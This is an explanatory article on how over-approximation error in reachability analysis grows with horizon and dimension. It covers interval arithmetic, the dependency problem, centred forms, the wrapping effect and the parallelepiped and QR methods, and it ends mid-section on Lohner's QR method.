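# How over-approximation error grows with horizon and dimension in reachability analysis

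## Reachable sets and how they prove safety

Reachability analysis is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as its designers require. An analyst takes a mathematical model of the system, computes a set that contains every state the model can reach, and checks whether that set touches a region the designers consider dangerous. Analysts apply the method to insulin pumps, flight controls, power grids and self-driving cars, and *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies it to robots controlled by a language model.

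The computed set is almost always larger than the true one. This excess, called the over-approximation error, tends to grow with the horizon (the number of steps or length of time a proof covers) and with the dimension n (the number of variables describing the system). The rate of growth largely determines how long a horizon a proof can cover and still be useful.

### States, steps and disturbances

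The state of a system is a list of numbers that fixes, together with outside influences, what happens next. For a car on a straight road two numbers may be enough, position and speed, so n = 2. A transition rule turns the state at step k into the state at step k+1:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k))

Here x(k) is the state, f is the rule and w(k) is the disturbance, an influence such as wind that the analyst cannot predict but knows will stay within a set W. The proof must hold for every sequence of disturbances that W allows, so it does not use probabilities. The reachable set at step k consists of all the states the system can be in at that step, given the allowed starts and disturbances. Many physical systems change continuously, and *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) gives the same definition for them with a differential equation in place of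 the step rule.

Suppose a water tank loses half its contents every hour and receives between 1 and 2 cubic metres from a pipe, so that x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), where x(k) is the volume after k hours and w(k) is the inflow over the next hour. If the tank starts with 4 to 6 cubic metres, it holds between 3 and 5 after one hour, between 2.5 and 4.5 after two, and between 2.25 and 4.25 after three. These three calculations cover all of the infinitely many combinations of starting volume and inflows, so they prove that the tank stays below a limit of 7 cubic metres at each hourly reading over the three hours.

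Simulation cannot prove safety, because it follows one history at a time. Standard numerical solvers also start from a single point and generally give no guaranteed error bounds, as *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (2026) points out. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a three-variable system with four operating modes 5,000 times from random starts, and only 6 runs entered one particular mode. They have also encountered realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily. Running more simulations is a poor remedy in high dimensions. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) that the number of simulated endpoints needed to approximate the reachable set to a given distance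 grows exponentially with dimension in the worst case.

### Proofs and false alarms

Here R(k) is the true reachable set at step k, C(k) is the computed set, and U is the unsafe set. If, at every step up to the horizon, C(k) contains R(k) and does not intersect U, then no run of the model enters U within the horizon. To ensure that C(k) contains R(k), the analyst starts with a set that contains all allowed starting states, then makes each C(k+1) large enough to contain f(x, w) for every x in C(k) and every w in W.

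Errors persist because the calculation of C(k+1) starts from all of C(k), including any points the system can never reach, so C(k+1) also contains the successors of those points.

Most algorithms compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set R(k), because R(k) itself often cannot be computed exactly. For many kinds of system, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case in a finite number of steps. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, whose result Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe, showed that with three or more variables the problem is undecidable even when space is divided into regions and the state moves at a constant velocity within each. A finite horizon restores decidability in some cases, but exact computation is still possible only for a limited number of system classes, according to *Adaptive Reachability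 Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, by Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues.

An over-approximation can prove that a system is safe, but it cannot by itself prove that the system is unsafe. Suppose an analyst of the water tank assumes a needlessly wide inflow range of 0 to 5 cubic metres. The computed range after one hour is then 2 to 8, which crosses the limit of 7, although the true maximum is 5. This is a false alarm, but the analyst cannot tell that from the computed set alone.

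Chen and Sankaranarayanan used the tool Flow* to bound the blood glucose of a simulated patient over 24 hours under two versions of an automated insulin controller. For one version, the computed set stayed below 260 mg/dl, which proves that limit for the model. For the other it did not, but this doesn't show that the second controller is worse, because the enclosure may just be looser. Showing that a controller is unsafe requires an actual run that reaches the unsafe set. The search for such runs is called falsification, and failing to find one does not prove safety, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

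Besides the geometry, a safety proof depends on correct software and a model that matches the system. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, found soundness bugs in two implementations of a widely used family of algorithms, and they propose that a separate, simpler program check each result. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, describes a mismatched model. A physicist blamed rounding for odd results, but guaranteed bounds ruled out rounding errors, and the fault was in the equations.

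### Arithmetic with sets

Interval arithmetic, the oldest tool for computing enclosures, replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. It defines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division on the resulting intervals.

| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | [a, b] + [c, d] = [a+c, b+d] | [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7] |
| Subtraction | [a, b] − [c, d] = [a−d, b−c] | [1, 2] − [3, 5] = [−4, −1] |
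| Multiplication | smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc, bd | [−1, 2] × [3, 5] = [−5, 10] |
| Division | [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], if [c, d] excludes 0 | [1, 2] ÷ [4, 5] = [0.2, 0.5] |

Each rule gives the exact range of results when the two intervals stand for unrelated quantities. When the same variable appears more than once in a formula, the result can be too wide.

Computers store a limited number of digits, so interval endpoints must be rounded outward to preserve the guarantee. For example, dividing [2, 4] by 3 gives [0.666…, 1.333…]. Ordinary rounding to two decimals would give [0.67, 1.33], which excludes possible values at both ends. Outward rounding moves the lower end down and the upper end up, giving [0.66, 1.34], which is slightly wider but still contains every possible value.

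Ramon Moore conceived interval analysis in 1958 at Lockheed and published the first systematic book on it in 1966, according to the memorial *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016). In *Interval analysis* (2000), Alefeld and Mayer trace some of the rules to work from 1951 and to a paper by Teruo Sunaga that drew little notice before Moore's book. By 1968, Moore had named computing "reachable sets" in control theory as a use for the method.

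With several variables, one interval for each gives a box, a set whose sides are parallel to the axes. A box in n dimensions takes only 2n numbers to store, but systems rarely turn boxes into boxes. Suppose a car has position p between 0 and 1 metre and speed v between 1 and 2 metres per second. After a one-second step, its position is p + v and its speed is the same. This is a linear map, meaning that each new variable is a sum of fixed multiples of the old ones. It sends the corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2) to (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 2). The square becomes a slanted parallelogram because the car travels further at higher speeds.

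Now add a disturbance that changes the speed by up to 0.1 in either direction. Every point of the parallelogram may shift up or down by that much, and the new reachable set consists of all the shifted points. This operation is the Minkowski sum, written ⊕:

A ⊕ B = {a + b : a in A, b in B}

For intervals, the Minkowski sum ⊕ is ordinary interval addition. In the first hour of the water tank example, [2, 3] ⊕ [1, 2] = [3, 5]. For the car, the sum turns the parallelogram into a hexagon with an area of 1.4. If A now stands for the matrix of the linear map, one step of any linear system with an added disturbance from the set W is R(k+1) = A·R(k) ⊕ W. Much of reachability analysis consists of repeating the linear map and the Minkowski sum efficiently.

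The smallest box around the hexagon has positions from 1 to 3 and speeds from 0.9 to 2.1, so its area is 2.4. It includes a car at position 1 with speed 2.1, which is impossible because only the slowest cars are still at position 1. Computing the next step from the box carries this impossible state forward, which causes the wrapping effect.

### Measuring the excess

The simplest measure of over-approximation error is the computed width of a variable's range divided by its true width. In the false alarm above, the computed range was 2 to 8 and the true range was 3 to 5, so the ratio is 6/2 = 3. A ratio of 1 means the bounds on that variable are exact.

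The ratio can miss over-approximation error. For the car, the box has exactly the same ranges of position and speed as the hexagon, so both ratios equal 1, yet more than 40 percent of the box is unreachable.

A second measure, the Hausdorff distance, captures this. It is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. When the computed set contains the true one, it is the farthest that any computed point lies from the true set. For the car's box it is about 0.71, from the corner (1, 2.1) to the slanted edge of the hexagon. For two intervals, it is the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends, which is 3 in the tank example.

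Both measures are hard to apply because they need the true set. Even when both sets are known, Wetzlinger and colleagues point out that computing the exact distance between them is NP-hard, and so intractable in general, for zonotopes, the shapes that many tools use. They use upper bounds instead. Simulated runs give a partial check. In *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026), several extreme simulated points fell on the boundary of the computed set, so no correct method could have drawn the boundary further in at those points.

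### True growth and artificial growth

A computed set can be wide even when the method is exact, because the system itself can spread its states apart. This spreading is true growth, and no method can remove it. Consider a system with one variable and the rule x(k+1) = 2·x(k), starting between 0.9 and 1.1. The width starts at 0.2 and doubles at every step, so after ten steps the range runs from 921.6 to 1,126.4, a width of 204.8. The system can reach every value in that range. An exact method computes this same range, so the ratio of computed to true width stays at 1 and the over-approximation error is zero at every step.

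Now suppose that the method makes each new interval 10 percent wider than necessary. The computed width then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 per step, where the 2 comes from the system and the 1.1 is artificial growth that comes only from the method. The artificial growth compounds, so the computed interval is 2.6 times too wide after 10 steps and almost 14,000 times too wide after 100.

The same slack matters much less in a system that contracts. With x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) and a starting width of 2, the ratio of widths grows exactly as before, but the Hausdorff distance falls from 0.05 after the first step to about 0.0016 after the tenth. Whether the error grows exponentially can thus depend on how it is measured, so any claim of exponential growth needs to specify the measure.

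For continuous systems, Liu and colleagues use a constant μ to limit how fast two runs can separate. Over a time T, the distance between them grows by at most a factor of e^(μT). If μ is negative, all runs draw together. If μ is positive, the distance may grow exponentially, but it may also grow more slowly because e^(μT) is only an upper bound.

Both kinds of growth can make a bound vacuous, meaning correct but too loose to rule out anything of interest. How soon this happens depends on the question being asked. For the doubling system, suppose an interval is useless once it is more than 1,000 wide. The exact reachable set passes that width at step 13, and the method with 10 percent slack passes it at step 11. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten steps.

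Moore's 1968 paper contains an example in which none of the interval's growth is over-approximation error. The values I(0), I(1), I(2), … of a certain integral obey the rule I(n) = 1 − n·I(n−1). Moore started from the correct statement that I(0) lies in [0.63, 0.64]. Step n multiplies the width by n, so after seven steps the interval is [−39.6, 10.8], with a width of 0.01 × 1 × 2 × … × 7 = 50.4. I(7) is actually about 0.112, and the definition of the integral already places it between 0 and 1/8, so the calculation adds no information. Better interval arithmetic would not narrow the result, because every value in the final interval follows from some starting value in [0.63, 0.64].

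Moore then applied the rule in reverse, so that each step divided the width instead of multiplying it. He started from the crude bound that I(9) lies between 0 and 0.1, and after nine steps he had I(0) to within 0.0000003.

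## Loose bounds from repeated variables

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, so its bounds can be too loose when a variable repeats. This is called the dependency problem. The simplest example is x − x, which is always zero. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The lower end comes from 0 − 1 and the upper end from 1 − 0, although x cannot be 0 and 1 at once.

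Plain evaluation replaces each variable with its interval and applies the rules in order. For x(1 − x) with x in [0.4, 0.6], the factor 1 − x also lies in [0.4, 0.6], so plain evaluation gives [0.4, 0.6] × [0.4, 0.6] = [0.16, 0.36]. The function equals 0.24 at both ends of the input interval and peaks at 0.25 in the middle, so the computed interval is 20 times as wide as the true range, [0.24, 0.25].

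*Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase of the interval discrete Fourier transform* (2022) gives a geometric explanation. With x on one axis and 1 − x on the other, the possible pairs form a diagonal line across a square, because the two numbers must add up to 1. Interval multiplication uses the whole square, so the bounds 0.16 and 0.36 come from the corners (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), which are not on the line.

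Repeated variables can cause false alarms even in trivial formulas. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) gives the example of 2x − x for x in [0, 1]. The formula equals x and is therefore never negative, but plain interval evaluation gives [−1, 2], so the proof of this fails.

### Rewriting the formula

Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision*, stress the difference between a function and an expression for it. Expressions that agree for every number can give very different intervals. Here are four ways to write x(1 − x), each evaluated on [0.4, 0.6]:

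| Expression | Computed interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| x − x² | [0.04, 0.44] | 0.40 |
| x(1 − x) | [0.16, 0.36] | 0.20 |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)·(x − 1/2) | [0.24, 0.26] | 0.02 |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² | [0.24, 0.25] | 0.01 |

The last expression gives the exact range because x occurs only once. Ramon Moore proved in 1966 that plain evaluation is exact, apart from rounding, if the function is continuous on the input box and each variable occurs at most once. Scholz (2011) calls such formulas single-use expressions in *Theoretical rate of convergence for interval inclusion functions*.

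The third and fourth rows differ only in how they compute the square. Multiplying [−0.1, 0.1] by itself gives [−0.01, 0.01], as if the two factors could have opposite signs. A squaring operation that takes one input gives [0, 0.01]. In *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013), squaring [−1, 2] gives [0, 4], but multiplying it by itself gives [−2, 4].

Rewriting also works for some functions of several variables. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) evaluates (x − y)/(x + y) with x in [6, 8] and y in [2, 4]. Plain evaluation gives [1/6, 3/4]. The equivalent expression 1 − 2/(1 + x/y) uses each variable once and gives the exact range, [1/5, 3/5].

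Often a function can't be written with each variable appearing only once. *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (2007) gives the example x·eˣ. Rewriting that leaves some variables repeated is less reliable. Factoring a polynomial often tightens its bounds, but Gavriliu's *Towards More Efficient Interval Analysis* (2005) gives a case where it loosens them. On [−1, 1], x² + 3x evaluates to [−3, 4] and x(x + 3) evaluates to [−4, 4], while the true range is [−2, 4].

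Another remedy is to show that the function only rises, or only falls, over the input interval. Its extremes then lie at the endpoints, and evaluating it there gives the exact range however often the variable occurs. For x in [−1, 1], plain evaluation of x·eˣ gives about [−2.72, 2.72]. The function rises throughout, so its true range is [−1/e, e], or about [−0.37, 2.72]. *Improving interval enclosures* (Neumaier, 2015) ranks this method among the most powerful techniques available to skilled users. The method doesn't apply directly to x(1 − x) on [0.4, 0.6], because that function rises and then falls.

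### Centred forms

A centred form starts from the function's value at one point, usually the midpoint of the input, and bounds how far the function can move away from that value. The best-known version, the mean-value form, uses the derivative f′, which is the function's slope. If m is the midpoint of an interval X, the mean value theorem says that for every x in X

f(x) = f(m) + f′(ξ)·(x − m)

for some point ξ between m and x. The position of ξ is unknown, so the method uses bounds on the slope over the whole of X:

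F(X) = f(m) + F′(X)·(X − m)

Here F′(X) is an interval containing every value of f′ on X. For x(1 − x) on [0.4, 0.6], the midpoint m is 0.5 and f(m) = 0.25. The slope is 1 − 2x, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2], and X − m is [−0.1, 0.1]. Their product is [−0.02, 0.02], and adding f(m) gives [0.23, 0.27]. This is four times as wide as the true range but a fifth as wide as the plain result.

Separating out a function's central value may not tighten the bound unless the remainder is simplified. Alefeld and Rokne (1981), in *On the Evaluation of Rational Functions in Interval Arithmetic*, consider (1 + x)/(2 + x) on an interval centred at 0, where the function equals 1/2. Writing it as 1/2 + [(1 + x)/(2 + x) − 1/2] gains nothing, because the bracket still contains the original formula. The bracket simplifies to x · 1/(2(2 + x)), which makes the factor of x explicit. On [−0.1, 0.1], the true range is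 about 0.050 wide. Plain evaluation gives a width of 0.150, and the simplified version gives 0.053.

### How fast the excess shrinks

Approximation order measures how quickly a method's excess width disappears as the input narrows. By the definition in Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, a method has order s if some constant C satisfies

computed width − true width ≤ C·εˢ

for every input box within a fixed region whose widest side is ε, with ε at most 1. C may depend on the function and the region, but not on where the box lies or how small it is.

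Under mild conditions, the excess width is at most proportional to the input width for plain evaluation (order 1) and to its square for centred forms (order 2). For x(1 − x) on an input of width ε centred at 1/2, the plain excess is ε − ε²/4 and the centred excess is 3ε²/4. Making the input ten times narrower cuts the plain excess roughly tenfold and the centred excess a hundredfold. According to Alefeld's *Enclosure Methods* (1990), Moore conjectured the quadratic rule for centred forms and Eldon Hansen proved it.

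The excess in the mean-value form scales as ε² because it comes from uncertainty about the slope multiplied by the distance from the midpoint. On a narrow input, the slope usually varies roughly in proportion to ε, and the distance is at most ε/2. In plain evaluation, each repeated occurrence of a variable contributes an error proportional to ε, with no second small factor to reduce it.

These orders are useful guides only for narrow inputs, because the definition allows C to be very large and terms that are negligible on narrow inputs can dominate on wide ones. The quadratic growth of the centred form's error also becomes a disadvantage once the input is wide enough. On [0, 1], both methods bound x(1 − x) by an interval of width 1. On [−0.5, 1.5], plain evaluation gives [−0.75, 2.25] and the centred form gives [−1.75, 2.25], while the true range is [−0.75, 0.25].

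The centred form gives tighter bounds than plain evaluation when the input is narrow enough, and the width required depends on the function. Neumaier's 2002 review includes the example 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1]. The input is only 0.2 wide, but the large coefficient makes the slope change sharply across it. Plain evaluation gives [10/21, 10/9], or about 0.48 to 1.11, which is close to the true range of about 0.48 to 1.003. The centred form gives an interval more than three times as wide as plain evaluation does, and it includes negative values that the function never takes.

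Centred forms have a separate weakness near stationary points, where the slope is zero. The function x(1 − x) has one at 0.5.

| Input | True width | Plain width | Centred width | Plain ÷ true | Centred ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.4] | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| [0.29, 0.31] | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.0084 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 20 | 4 |
| [0.49, 0.51] | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 200 | 4 |

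Away from the stationary point at 0.5, narrowing the input makes the centred result almost exact. Around 0.5, the centred result stays four times as wide as the true range however narrow the input becomes, because both widths shrink with the square of the input width. Plain evaluation does even worse there, since its result becomes ever wider relative to the true range as the input narrows.

Gavriliu measured how much tighter bounds help in a search for the points where a two-variable polynomial equals zero. The algorithm repeatedly halved boxes and discarded any whose computed range excluded zero. With plain evaluation, it ended with 12,407 boxes, and those that contained solutions made up less than 6 percent of the total area. With Gavriliu's midpoint Taylor form, a higher-order relative of the mean-value form, it ended with 788 boxes, and those that contained solutions made up 90 percent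 of the area. The running time fell only from 84 to 63 seconds because each evaluation took longer.

The same thesis introduces a form expanded around a corner of the box instead of its midpoint. For polynomials, this form is guaranteed to give less excess than plain evaluation on inputs of any size. A search over a much larger region, 200 units on each side, took 319 seconds with the corner form and 515 seconds with the midpoint form.

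### Dependence, cancellation and wrapping

In a 2002 review, Neumaier distinguishes three sources of overestimation. Dependence is the general case, in which one or more variables occur several times. It affects even (1 + x)/(2 + x), which has no subtraction and only a few operations.

Cancellation occurs when an addition or subtraction should produce a result much smaller than the quantities that go into it. With ordinary numbers the large parts cancel, but with intervals the widths add. Neumaier's example is

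1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²)

which is zero for every x between −1 and 1. On [−0.1, 0.1], plain evaluation gives about [−0.20, 0.22]. A centred form reduces this to about [−0.04, 0.04]. Taylor models, which extend centred forms to higher powers, can cancel much more of the shared part before any interval arithmetic takes place.

Wrapping comes from long chains of operations that depend on only a few variables. It also magnifies the bounds on rounding errors, so a long calculation can produce a uselessly wide interval even when the starting data are exact. The car from the previous section is a small example. Without the disturbance, the box after one second has positions p + v in [1, 3] and speeds v in [1, 2]. Subtracting the speed from the new position should recover the starting position p, in [0, 1], but the box gives [1, 3] − [1, 2] = [−1, 2]. The result is too wide because the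 new position and the speed both depend on v, and the box does not record that connection.

For this reason Neumaier treats cancellation and wrapping as special forms of dependence. Moore's theorem on single occurrences supports this classification. If each variable occurs only once in a continuous formula, plain evaluation is exact, however many subtractions there are and however deeply they are nested.

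Authors use the term "wrapping effect" differently. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase of the interval discrete Fourier transform* gives it as another name for the dependency problem. *InTAct* (2025), which uses intervals in training neural networks, reserves "wrapping" for the repeated enclosure of results in boxes as they pass from layer to layer. Reachability analysis usually uses this narrower meaning.

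### When a loose result becomes the next input

Suppose a system follows the rule x(k+1) = x(k)·(1 − x(k)) and starts in [0.4, 0.6]. Plain evaluation gives [0.16, 0.36] after one step. The second step starts from that interval and gives [0.16, 0.36] × [0.64, 0.84] = [0.1024, 0.3024]. The true range after two steps is [0.1824, 0.1875]. The computed interval is 20 times as wide as the true range after the first step and 39 times as wide after the second.

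Computing only the second step exactly would not fix this. The exact range of x(1 − x) over [0.16, 0.36] is [0.1344, 0.2304], which is still about 19 times as wide as the true reachable set because most values in [0.16, 0.36] are unreachable after the first step.

Combining the two steps into one formula gives x(1 − x)·(1 − x(1 − x)), which contains the starting value four times. Each further step doubles the count, so the formula for ten steps contains it 1,024 times. Evaluating each step exactly would still give an exact result for a single variable, because a continuous function turns an interval into another interval. With two or more variables, even exact bounds on each variable can include unreachable states, as the car's box did.

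## The wrapping effect over many steps

Over many steps, the wrapping effect can make a computed box grow exponentially even when the true set does not grow. Ramon Moore described the effect in 1965 (Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher, *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, 2016). Kühn wrote in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (1998) that it left interval methods with a "stigma of exponential overestimation".

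### A rotating square

When a square with corners at (±1, ±1) turns 45 degrees about its centre, the smallest axis-aligned box around it is √2, or about 1.41, times as wide as the original square. This box still gives the exact range of each variable. The second step turns the whole box, including the parts outside the turned square, and the next box is twice as wide as the original square. The true set has by then turned 90 degrees and covers the same points as at the start. After eight steps, a full turn, the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area.

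This matters even when the starting set is small. Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, starts the same rotation from a single point, so the only uncertainty comes from rounding 1/√2. After 100 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ (Rump's figure of more than 10¹⁶ is too high), so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ becomes an error of about 0.1.

Taking smaller steps increases the over-approximation error. When a point (x, y) turns by an angle θ, its new first coordinate is x·cos θ − y·sin θ. If x and y both range from −r to r, the new coordinate ranges from −r(cos θ + sin θ) to r(cos θ + sin θ) for any θ up to 90 degrees. Each step therefore multiplies the width of the enclosing box by cos θ + sin θ.

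| Angle per step | Steps per full turn | Growth per step | Growth per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 1.414 | 16 |
| 30° | 12 | 1.366 | 42 |
| 10° | 36 | 1.158 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 1.017 | 480 |

For a small θ in radians, the factor is about 1 + θ and a full turn takes 2π/θ steps, so the growth per turn approaches e^(2π), about 535, as θ shrinks. Only the quarter turn causes no growth, because it maps a box onto a box. Shortening the time step of an oscillating system to reduce other errors increases the wrapping error.

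### Why minus signs matter

The rotation is one case of the linear rule x(k+1) = A·x(k) + b, where b is a box of possible disturbances. Multiplying an interval by a number a multiplies its width by |a|, whether a is positive or negative, and adding intervals adds their widths. The box widths therefore obey

width(k+1) = |A|·width(k) + width(b)

where width(k) lists the widths of all the variables at step k, and |A| is the matrix A with its minus signs removed. Without disturbances, the widths after k steps are |A|ᵏ·width(0).

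The true ranges after k steps have widths |Aᵏ|·width(0). The state is Aᵏ·x(0), and each starting value appears only once in the formula for each variable, so interval evaluation is exact by Moore's theorem on single occurrences. This calculation multiplies the matrices first and takes absolute values at the end. Repeated boxing takes absolute values at every step, so positive and negative terms that should cancel add up instead. For example, two 45-degree turns make a quarter turn, whose matrix A² has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so |A²| leaves the widths of the square unchanged. Repeated boxing uses |A|², which has a 1 in every position and doubles the widths.

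The long-run growth rate of a matrix's powers is set by its spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. A matrix that rotates has complex eigenvalues, whose absolute values measure the stretching. In the long run, the true widths grow or shrink like ρ(A)ᵏ and the box widths like ρ(|A|)ᵏ, where ρ(|A|) is never smaller than ρ(A). For a rotation by θ, ρ(A) is 1 and ρ(|A|) is cos θ + sin θ.

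If A has no negative entries, |A|ᵏ and |Aᵏ| are the same, and the box gives the exact range of every variable at every step. This holds for the car in the first section, whose matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), even though its box contains states that the car cannot reach. If ρ(|A|) < 1, the box widths converge to a limit that does not depend on the starting widths. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, credits this result to Mayer and Warnke. If ρ(A) < 1 < ρ(|A|), the boxes grow without bound even though the true set shrinks towards a limit.

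The gap between the two rates can widen with dimension. For some values of n, including every power of 2, there is a length-preserving n × n matrix A whose entries are all ±1/√n. Removing the signs gives ρ(|A|) = √n, the largest value possible for a length-preserving matrix. In 64 dimensions, such a matrix can return every point to its starting position after two steps, but the box is then 64 times as wide as it was at the start.

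### A filter that settles while its bounds explode

Revol's example is a digital filter, which computes each output from recent inputs u and its own two previous outputs:

x(k) = 1.8·x(k−1) − 0.9·x(k−2) + 0.047·(u(k−2) + u(k−1) + u(k))

The first output is 0, the second lies between 1 and 1.1, and every input lies between 9.95 and 10.05. With the last two outputs as the state, A has rows (0, 1) and (−0.9, 1.8). Its spectral radius is about 0.949, so the effect of the starting values decays. The spectral radius of |A| is about 2.208. Revol simulated the filter with random inputs and then ran the same recurrence in interval arithmetic.

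| Step | Simulated output | Width of computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 117 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 3.2 × 10⁵ |
| 50 | 15.0 | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.1 × 10³³ |
| 500 | 14.1 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

By step 8 the interval is already wider than the output is large. The exact formula shows how little of this the filter itself causes. With disturbances included, the true widths are

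|Aᵏ|·width(0) + (|A⁰| + |A¹| + … + |Aᵏ⁻¹|)·width(b)

For the filter, this stays below 0.6 at every step, even if the inputs vary in the worst possible way.

Revol also obtained narrow bounds by running the recurrence for each of the four combinations of extreme starting value and extreme input. Over the first ten steps, the results differed by about 1 percent of the output. These runs hold the input constant, so they do not cover inputs that vary from step to step. The number of combinations also grows as 4ⁿ with the dimension n, which rules the approach out for large systems.

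A better remedy is to compute a new box only at every k-th step. Applying the rule k times gives

x(m+k) = Aᵏ·x(m) + (A⁰ + A¹ + … + Aᵏ⁻¹)·b

If ρ(A) is below 1, the entries of Aᵏ shrink towards zero as k grows, so ρ(|Aᵏ|) is less than 1 for some k. The analyst finds such a k, computes Aᵏ with its signs intact, and wraps the set in a box only once every k steps. The analyst computes the states in between directly from the most recent box.

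For the filter, the smallest k that works is 10. Boxing the state after each of ten steps multiplies the width by about 2,750 in the long run, but boxing it once after a single ten-step jump multiplies the width by 0.78. The filter turns its state by about 18 degrees per step, so ten steps make roughly half a turn, which maps a box almost onto a smaller copy of itself. With k = 10, the computed output width settles at about 1.2, roughly twice the true width.

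Revol calls this approach ad hoc and says it does not generalise. It works only if the rule stays the same at every step and the true system contracts. For filters, her physical interpretation is that the sampling interval was too short for the signal to change much between steps.

### True and artificial growth in one matrix

Many systems do spread their states apart, and for those the two kinds of growth must be distinguished. In the 2002 review of Taylor models, Neumaier gave the example of the matrix with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7), which describes motion near an unstable equilibrium of a two-variable system. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so in the long run true errors double at each step. The matrix also preserves area, because it stretches one direction by as much as it shrinks another.

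Removing the signs from the matrix entries gives rows (6.2, 3.8) and (6.3, 3.7), which both add up to 10, so a box with equal widths grows exactly tenfold at every step. The true ranges also grow tenfold in the first step. After the second step, they are 24 and 26 times their original width, but the box is 100 times its original width. If both variables start with a width of 10⁻¹⁵, then after 35 steps the true ranges are at most about 0.00024 wide, while the box is 10²⁰ wide.

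Neumaier also proved a lower bound on this kind of growth. It applies to any method that stores its accumulated error as a box and carries the box forward one step at a time, which includes Taylor models unless they have additional protection. Let e(k) be the list of error bounds after k steps. To be correct, the next list must satisfy

e(k+1) ≥ |A|·e(k)

for every variable. Because |A| has no negative entries, the theory of non-negative matrices guarantees that it has an eigenvector u with no negative entries and with eigenvalue q = ρ(|A|). Scale u so that its largest entry is 1. If rounding introduces an error of at least δ into each variable at the first step, then e(1) ≥ δu. Multiplying by |A| gives e(2) ≥ qδu, and repeating the argument gives

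e(k) ≥ qᵏ⁻¹·δu

So if q is greater than 1, the error bounds must grow exponentially, however accurate the arithmetic. Suppose δ is 10⁻¹⁶ and the analyst can tolerate an error of 0.01. A proof over 1,000 steps then requires q to be at most about 1.033, and a proof over 10,000 steps requires q to be at most about 1.003.

The volume of the error box grows even faster. If u has no zero entries, each side grows at least in proportion to q^T over T steps, so the volume of an n-dimensional box grows at least in proportion to q^(nT), where the exponent is the product of the dimension and the horizon. With q = 1.1, 10 variables and 100 steps, each side grows by a factor of about 14,000 and the volume by a factor of about 10⁴¹. Neumaier points out that many physical systems preserve volume, so for them all of this growth in volume is artificial. In these systems, q is almost always at least 1 and usually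 well above it.

Volume can overstate how much the error matters in practice. A safety limit on a single variable depends on the width of the box in that direction, which grows as q^T, while the volume grows as q^(nT). Volume can also miss an error, because a long, thin sliver can have almost no volume. Kühn prefers the Hausdorff distance for this reason.

### Boxes with moving axes

Much of the excess comes from keeping the sides of the box parallel to the original axes. Several methods instead use a centre c, a matrix B and a box r to represent the set of points c + B·y with y in r. The columns of B are the directions of the edges, so the set is a parallelepiped, or slanted box.

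The parallelepiped method lets the edges move with the system:

1. Multiply the edges by A. The carried set becomes A·c + (A·B)·y, so choosing A·B as the new edge matrix leaves the box r unchanged and adds no excess.
2. Express the new errors of this step, a small box z, in the slanted coordinates by computing (A·B)⁻¹·z.
3. Enclose the result in a box and add it to r.

The method suits pure rotations because they keep the edges perpendicular. Most other matrices pull all the edges towards the direction they stretch most. The parallelepiped becomes a needle and its edge matrix becomes ill-conditioned, meaning its inverse turns small inputs into very large outputs. A needle with fixed edge directions must be extremely long to cover even a tiny square. With Neumaier's matrix, covering a new square error at the tenth step enlarges that error's range by a factor of up to 47 million.

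Rudolf Lohner's QR method, developed in the 1980s, gives up an exact fit in return for axes that remain perpendicular:

1. Multiply the edges by A, as before.
2. Factor the result as A·B = Q·R. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is upper triangular, meaning that every entry below its diagonal is zero.
3. Use Q as the new axes. The new box has widths |R|·width(r) + |Qᵀ|·width(z), where Qᵀ is the inverse of Q.

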